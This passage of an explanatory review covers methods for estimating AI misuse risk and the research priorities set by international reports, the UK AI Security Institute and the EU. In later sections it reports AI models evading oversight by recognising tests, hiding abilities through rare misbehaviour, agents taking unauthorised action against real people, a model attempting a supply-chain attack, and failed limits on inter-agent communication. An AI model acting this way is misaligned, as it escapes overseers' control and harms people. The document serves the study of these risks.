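| | AI that solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The earlier figure of $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, whose average is usually well above its peak. The similarity of the two figures therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference.

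### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm. AI that could solve every benchmark task increased it further. Models have improved greatly since then, so the estimates for the stronger AI are probably more relevant now.

The team found no consistent difference in how much AI helped beginners and experts, and none of the four factors drove the rise in every scenario. No single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty either, so one good study of, for example, the number of criminal groups wouldn't narrow the ranges much.

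The largest increase from the AI of 2025 was in the scenario where amateurs trick firms into paying invoices to the wrong account. This is plausible, since language models write convincing emails. However, neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the link between test scores and harm is weakest in this scenario.

In the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to make attackers less dangerous. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But at least part of the drop in estimated risk comes from the method, because their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which cut off the rare, very large losses and lowered the average.

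Only the ransomware scenario has estimates from both human experts and Claude. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together widened these gaps, and in places the human experts' estimate of the increase in harm was more than ten times Claude's. If the human experts were right, the other eight risk models probably understate the danger.

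The human answers also had flaws. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the value without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

Two simplifications raise the estimates. The risk models leave out any improvement in defences, and they assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities. The team suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the AI's safeguards. In the fraud example, if safeguards kept four-fifths of the criminals from using AI and the $76 million rise shrank in proportion, it would be about $15 million. A company could then estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents, which it can't do with a capability threshold.

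### Looking for hazards before an incident

SaferAI began with attacks that criminals already carry out. Murray and colleagues say their approach can't deal with an entirely new kind of attack, because nobody has a baseline for it or knows to ask about it.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system instead. It adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. To assess a plant, engineers usually break it into pumps, valves and switches, look up how often each fails and calculate how often the failures combine into an accident. A language model has no parts like these, so the researchers trace pathways to harm from its capabilities, knowledge and affordances (what it can access and act on).

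In bottleneck analysis, their main technique, an analyst takes one of these aspects at a time, imagines it at its highest plausible level and leaves the others as they are. An analyst can find a possible crime this way even if nobody has committed it. The hospital's letter-writing assistant has knowledge of drugs and can write convincing letters, but a doctor has to approve each one. Suppose its access grew until it could send letters by itself. The clerk who wants opioids for a friend would no longer need a doctor's approval, and could request a hundred letters as easily as one.

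The analyst also considers harms from competence and harms from incompetence separately. An assistant can do harm by writing a convincing forged letter or by mishearing the name of a drug. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from competence, but ordinary tests mostly look for mistakes. Some harms involve both, as when a system plans very well but doesn't understand the side effects of its plan.

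Analysts next rate likelihood and severity in wide bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten. One way to estimate likelihood is to multiply the chance that a dangerous ability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it and the chance that harm follows. With invented values of 50%, 10% and 1%, the result is one in 2,000, which an analyst would record as "between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000".

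Wide bands reflect uncertainty more accurately when evidence is thin, but they can hide a real change. If one band ran from $10 million to $100 million, the estimate in the fraud example would stay in that band even though the harm rose almost fivefold.

The researchers chose breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), objects that this leaves a potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios. Still, the two methods seem fairly compatible, since a team could search widely with bands and then build a detailed model for the few pathways that look worst.

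### Who is the attacker?

Every number so far depends on who is attacking. Suppose AI raises a beginner's chance of success from 0.1% to 2%, and a professional's from 10% to 12%. The uplift is twentyfold for the beginner and 1.2-fold for the professional, yet over 500 attempts each, both groups would have about ten more successes. A company that reported only the ratio would make about the same extra harm look large for beginners and small for professionals.

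In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) found that developers often leave such assumptions unstated or describe attackers inconsistently. The taxonomy describes an attacker by six attributes, each with several levels. The second column applies them to the fraud example.

| Attribute | A detail that would change the estimate |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can the group adapt an AI tool, or only use it as sold? |
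| Prior domain knowledge | Has anyone in it worked in company finance? |
| Organisational capacity | Does it have two members or fifty? |
| Operational infrastructure | Does it already have the equipment and accounts it needs? |
| Financial capacity | Can it afford months of failed attempts? |
| Time horizon | Does it need money this week or next year? |

SaferAI's scale combines most of these into single levels. Its middle level, for example, means about ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million, several months and equipment they already own. The scale fits a typical criminal gang but not a wealthy beginner or an expert with no money, and AI might help those two in very different ways.

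Zhang wants developers to write down the attacker's profile before they test a model, much as medical researchers register a trial's design before they see the results. Otherwise a company could test first and then choose a profile that makes the results look reassuring. The choice of profile matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them if the profile turns out to be wrong.

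Some specialists think AI researchers imagine attackers who are too ambitious. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable technology to sophisticated inventions, and that many predicted threats remain hypothetical.

The history is a good reason to doubt a high estimate of the number of attempts at something like an engineered virus. It is a weaker reason to expect terrorists to ignore AI, because a chatbot is cheap and easy to use. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, interviewed former members of the armed group Boko Haram, who said they had started using AI years earlier. Juelich reports that the group uses it in combat and in daily operations. An analyst can learn from interviews like these that at least one group uses AI, but much less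 about whether any such group would attempt a catastrophe or succeed.

### When the numbers are too weak

Some analysts break the risk of catastrophic terrorism into factors but rate each factor in words instead of numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) does this to examine how wars outside the great powers could affect such terrorism, using the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity as its factors. It concludes that more of these wars are "likely or probable" to raise the expected harm, mainly because attacks would succeed more often. This rating expresses the analysts' confidence that harm would rise but not how much it would rise, so a 5% increase and a tenfold increase could get the same rating.

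In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. The researchers imagine a cyber, biological or chemical attack and ask which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might have contributed to it. They describe two hypothetical attacks and make nine predictions that events could prove false.

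Stephen Casper, one of the authors, explained in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) that a major event is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The group took this threshold from AI laws. Casper hopes the work will help prevent the first attack or, failing that, lead to a better-informed debate afterwards so that there isn't a second.

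Casper expects that the attackers will probably use either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards. This helps researchers choose what to work on, because it identifies two places where work on safeguards is most needed. But the prediction means little unless somebody defines "poor" in advance, because almost any safeguard that failed will look poor after a successful attack.

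The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows how strict such a definition can be. Its forecasters had to predict when a government would restrict the release of a powerful AI system. A government then suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this didn't count, because the written rule required a restriction on release and the models had already been released. Following the written rule prevented anyone from changing the definition to suit a forecast, though people may find the ruling pedantic.

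Nobody can score even well-defined predictions about the first attack until it happens. A company also can't work out from them how much to spend on preventing it, because they describe how an attack would probably unfold but not how likely one is.

### Are the numbers falsely precise?

A figure like $96 million comes from four guesses, though it looks like a measurement. Readers may remember the figure without the range around it. A company could also choose guesses that produce the answer it wants.

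Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts can only assign probabilities to catastrophes they have thought of, and that they tend to think of ones that resemble the past. They propose writing and refining scenarios systematically before estimating anything. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026), Carpenter points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks.

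SaferAI defends explicit estimates on the grounds that they can be proved wrong. If a company writes that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, almost any outcome will fit. But if it predicts a tenfold increase and the recorded damage stays level, it has to find out which factor was wrong.

This defence works well for the fraud example. The model predicts 2 successful frauds a year without AI's help and 9.6 with it. If frauds occur independently, a year with six or more has about a 2% chance under the first estimate and a 92% chance under the second, so one year of complete records would usually show which estimate fits better. Real data would be messier because victims hide attacks and other factors change the losses. In one survey that SaferAI used, the average ransom payment halved between 2024 and 2025, a drop large enough to hide a doubling caused by AI.

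The defence mostly fails for rare attacks. If AI raised the chance of an attack from 1% a year to 4.8%, the same 4.8-fold increase, the chance of a year without one would only fall from 99% to about 95%. Telling the two rates apart would take decades without an attack, and the AI systems would have changed many times by then. Estimating the risk step by step would still help show where two people disagree, as Anthropic's formulas also do. For instance, they may differ only on how many people would try.

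Murray and colleagues don't recommend basing decisions on their exact figures yet, but they think comparisons between scenarios can already help set priorities. That may be too optimistic for the eight scenarios that no panel of human experts has estimated. The simulated experts' estimates made spies look less dangerous with AI, partly because the ranges were too narrow, and similar errors could easily put other scenarios in the wrong order.

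## Priorities shared across institutions

Governments, companies and researchers can agree on which risks need research even when they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Several international groups have published shared lists of these risks. People with very different interests have to accept each list, which affects what goes on it and whether the risks are ranked.

### The International AI Safety Report

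Bengio and colleagues sort eight risks of general-purpose AI into three groups:

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Criminal use of AI-generated content; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs; loss of human autonomy |

"Malicious use" means the same as misuse. The systemic risks come from widespread use of AI across society, so they are similar to structural risk.

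The writers reviewed evidence published before December 2025. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations then reviewed a combined draft, as did senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers decided which comments to accept, so no government or company could veto a finding. The published list of nominating countries includes China and India but not the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

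The evidence is stronger for some groups of risks than for others. It is fairly strong for cyberattacks, which are a form of malicious use. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and AI companies have caught criminals and state-linked groups using their models. It remains unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more.

There is much less evidence on loss of control, a type of malfunction. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February they judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, though models had become better at telling tests from real use. OpenAI's July incident makes that judgement look less secure but doesn't contradict it, because the company could still switch its models off.

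AI's effect on jobs, a systemic risk, is unclear despite plenty of data. Early studies found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Economists disagree about whether new jobs will replace the lost ones.

Bengio and colleagues don't rank the eight risks, even though governments commissioned the work so that institutions could act in proportion to each risk's severity and likelihood. The most likely reason is that they make no policy recommendations, and a ranking would be very close to one. The evidence is also hard to compare, since cyberattacks already have victims while the case for loss of control rests largely on theory and laboratory studies.

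The 2026 edition also set priorities by leaving risks out. It dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI and to complement a United Nations panel with a wider remit. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, however, experts gave environmental harm more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic safeguards, so the eight risks may not be the eight worst.

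*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, another international group's report for the World Internet Conference (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), does name the most urgent risks: misuse and crime, threats to reliable information, and risks to critical systems. It recommends quick containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms, long-term monitoring for those that accumulate slowly, and tests and capability thresholds before release for those that could be widespread and hard to reverse.

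This approach avoids having to decide how many scams would be as bad as one pandemic. But Qiao and colleagues call a risk "pressing" largely because it has already caused harm, and they recommend "forward-looking assessment" for catastrophic risks. A research team that worked only on the pressing risks would start too late on the catastrophic ones.

### The Singapore Consensus

In May 2026 Singapore hosted a two-day meeting to agree on what AI safety researchers should work on. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the results in July as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a companion to the *International AI Safety Report*.

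More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and of government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. They took part as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything. The case for working together is that rivals in AI development often share an interest in managing its risks.

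Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues give priorities in seven policy areas, from cyber misuse to mental health, without ranking the areas. They report a high level of agreement, but it is easier to get more than 100 people to accept a broad list than a short one. A steering committee of 14 oversaw the work, and three lead writers, Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, updated the 2025 text to reflect the past year's developments.

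The three parts of the 2025 edition covered assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience, because growing numbers of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. For the hospital's letter-writing assistant, researchers could test how well it forges opioid letters (assessment), train it to refuse (building), and watch for suspicious requests (control). For resilience, pharmacists would telephone the ward to check a letter, which helps even when the other three measures fail.

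The new edition also singles out three developments from the past year:

- **Misuse is growing**, especially cyberattacks and sexual abuse images. New models abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%, or more than elevenfold.
- **Open-weight models are catching up.** They are an estimated three to twelve months behind the best closed models.
- **Models increasingly undermine oversight**, for example by recognising tests. Developers also use AI to supervise AI, so people may struggle to check the supervision itself.

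For open-weight models, one priority is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues consider this the hardest safeguard to remove after release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested it on open-weight protein models, and reported in October that filtering was effective and selective but might not survive further training by someone trying to restore the lost ability.

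The contributors think the science on child sexual abuse images is comparatively mature and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A funder who ranked research by severity alone would therefore miss that a very serious risk can need little new research.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. One is "least privilege", giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. Under this principle, the hospital's assistant could draft letters but not send them. Some principles are well established, while methods for groups of interacting agents are still at the research stage.

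### The UK institute's agenda

AISI has to choose work for its own staff, so its list is more specific. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* dates from May 2025 and is still its latest full agenda. It has six risk domains:

| Domain | Concern | Example of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | People use AI to attack computer systems | More than 80 automated tests, plus experts who look for the limit of a model's ability |
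| Dual-use science | Scientific skill that could also serve misuse | Details withheld |
| Criminal misuse | AI helps with other crimes | Checking whether models answer requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement |
| Autonomous systems | AI escapes control or does harm without meaningful oversight | 50 tasks that test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet |
| Societal resilience | Widespread use of AI disrupts society | Tracking overreliance on AI and market instability caused by interacting agents |
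| Human influence | AI manipulates or deceives people | A game in which people and chatbots try to deceive each other |

AISI gives three reasons for choosing a research area: the risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, the most advanced AI in particular makes it worse, and a government-backed organisation is well placed to work on solutions. The last reason is sensible, because AISI can work with police and intelligence agencies in ways that most universities can't. But it also means a serious risk could be missing from AISI's list because somebody else is better placed to study it.

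The autonomous systems team uses fault trees and STPA to map how people could lose control of an AI system. It then breaks the abilities a model would need into smaller skills and tests each one. AISI also plans to study models that hide their abilities by misbehaving very rarely. If a model misbehaved once in 10,000 runs, it would have about a 90% chance of going undetected in 1,000 test runs, but it would misbehave about 100 times in a million real uses.

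In its agenda, AISI planned to test whether restrictions on communication between AI systems might fail. About a year later, such a restriction failed in OpenAI's July incident. The agenda's entry on market instability covers harm that arises between agents, which none of the early lists did.

The agenda has no separate domain for AI that speeds up AI research. In October 2026, AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were emerging earlier, during AI development. The institute repeated the concern in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. In a passage quoted in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was accelerating development. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace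 human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

The institute's own testing was hazardous too. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they rely on. The institute has since tightened the security of its tests.

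AISI also funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project. It chose the first 60 projects in February 2026, when total funding reached £27 million.

### The EU's named risks

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The strictest part applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign up to that part must assess each of these models for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

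Companies must also search for other systemic risks. They consider possible harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They look at what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what it has access to, and decide which of these harms count as systemic. For each systemic risk, they must develop scenarios and set criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

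EU law and the *International AI Safety Report* use "systemic" differently. In the AI Act, the term refers to large-scale harm from the most capable models. All four of the code's named risks would count as malicious use or malfunctions in the international report, and the code names neither of that report's two systemic risks.

| Risk | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus | AISI | EU code |
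|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Named |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Named |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Named |
| Manipulation | Yes | Partly, under mental health | Yes | Named |
| Scams and abusive images | Yes | Abusive images | Yes | Not named |
| Unreliable systems | Yes | Mainly for agents | Partly, under societal resilience | Not named |
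| Overreliance on AI | Yes | Partly, under mental health | Yes | Not named |
| Lost jobs | Yes | No separate area | Partly, under societal resilience | Not named |

All four lists include the first three risks. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because many of the same people worked on several lists. Bengio chaired the international report and sat on the Singapore steering committee, and Casper and Mindermann worked on both documents. AISI helps run the international report's secretariat, and people from AISI and the EU's AI Office contributed in Singapore.

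The EU's list probably makes research on its four risks steadier. OpenAI, for example, dropped persuasion in 2025 and returned to it in a document written to meet its legal duties. Researchers may need years to learn how to measure manipulation, and they can't easily do that if each revision of a company's framework might drop the subject.

The same list could reduce research on risks outside it. A regulator can easily see that a company has left out a listed risk such as cyberattacks, but not that it barely looked for unlisted ones. A company short of staff will therefore assign the people it has to the listed risks, where an omission would be noticed. Most of the safety frameworks that SaferAI scored did not commit to searching for other risks.

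Outside auditors could make it easier to detect when a company has searched only superficially for risks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent auditors access to companies' confidential information. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI, a wider range than the EU's four named risks. An auditor could ask to see which risks a company had considered and why it rejected some of them. If companies also published these reasons, as OpenAI partly does, researchers elsewhere could study the rejected risks.

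### Asking experts what to research

In a 2025 survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien and colleagues ranked research areas by multiplying each area's average rating for importance by its average rating for the progress that an extra $10 million would bring. Practical work ranked higher than theory.

Six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues single out tests for deception, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Research on how AI agents interact also scored consistently well. A year later, Vaid showed how cheating spreads between agents.

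Because so few people rated each area, the exact order means little. The leading areas scored between 19.13 and 21.25, a gap of about two points. Each score is the product of two average ratings. If four people rate an area, and both sets of ratings have an average of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, each average has a standard error of 0.4. The score then has a standard error of about 2.5, which is larger than the whole gap. The survey is better evidence that testing and monitoring belong near the top than that any one area ranks above the next.

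Multiplying averages can also hide disagreement. Suppose one expert gives an area 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another gives it 1 and 5. Both averages are 3, so the area scores 9, although each expert's own ratings multiply to only 5. Neither expert would fund it, one because it seems intractable and the other because it seems unimportant. Yet it would rank above an area that both rated 3 for importance and 2 for tractability, which scores 6.

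A common objection to such surveys is that experts favour their own fields. They may have chosen a field because they thought it important, and they may benefit if it gets more funding. With so few ratings, even a mild bias would matter. If two of four raters worked in an area and each added one point to both ratings, averages of 4 would become 4.5. The score, which is the product of the two averages, would rise from 16 to 20.25, enough to put the area among the top-ranked.

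Leaving out the specialists would create a different problem, because they know best whether $10 million would produce progress. One remedy is to ask specialists about tractability and a wider group about importance. Another is to publish insiders' and outsiders' ratings separately, though that would need far more than three or four ratings per area.

Two surveys published in 2026 covered risks or national security rather than research. In the MIT-led survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic safeguards, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. These estimates give a funder little reason to drop any of the risks. Because the experts rated risks rather than research projects, a high score could be a reason for a new law or wider use of an existing safeguard rather than more research.

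The other survey, of the US national security community, shows how quickly expert opinion can go out of date. It closed before the recent incidents in which developers lost control of advanced models. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes a comment that many respondents had already revised their predictions in the preceding months and that the incidents would surely have influenced the results.
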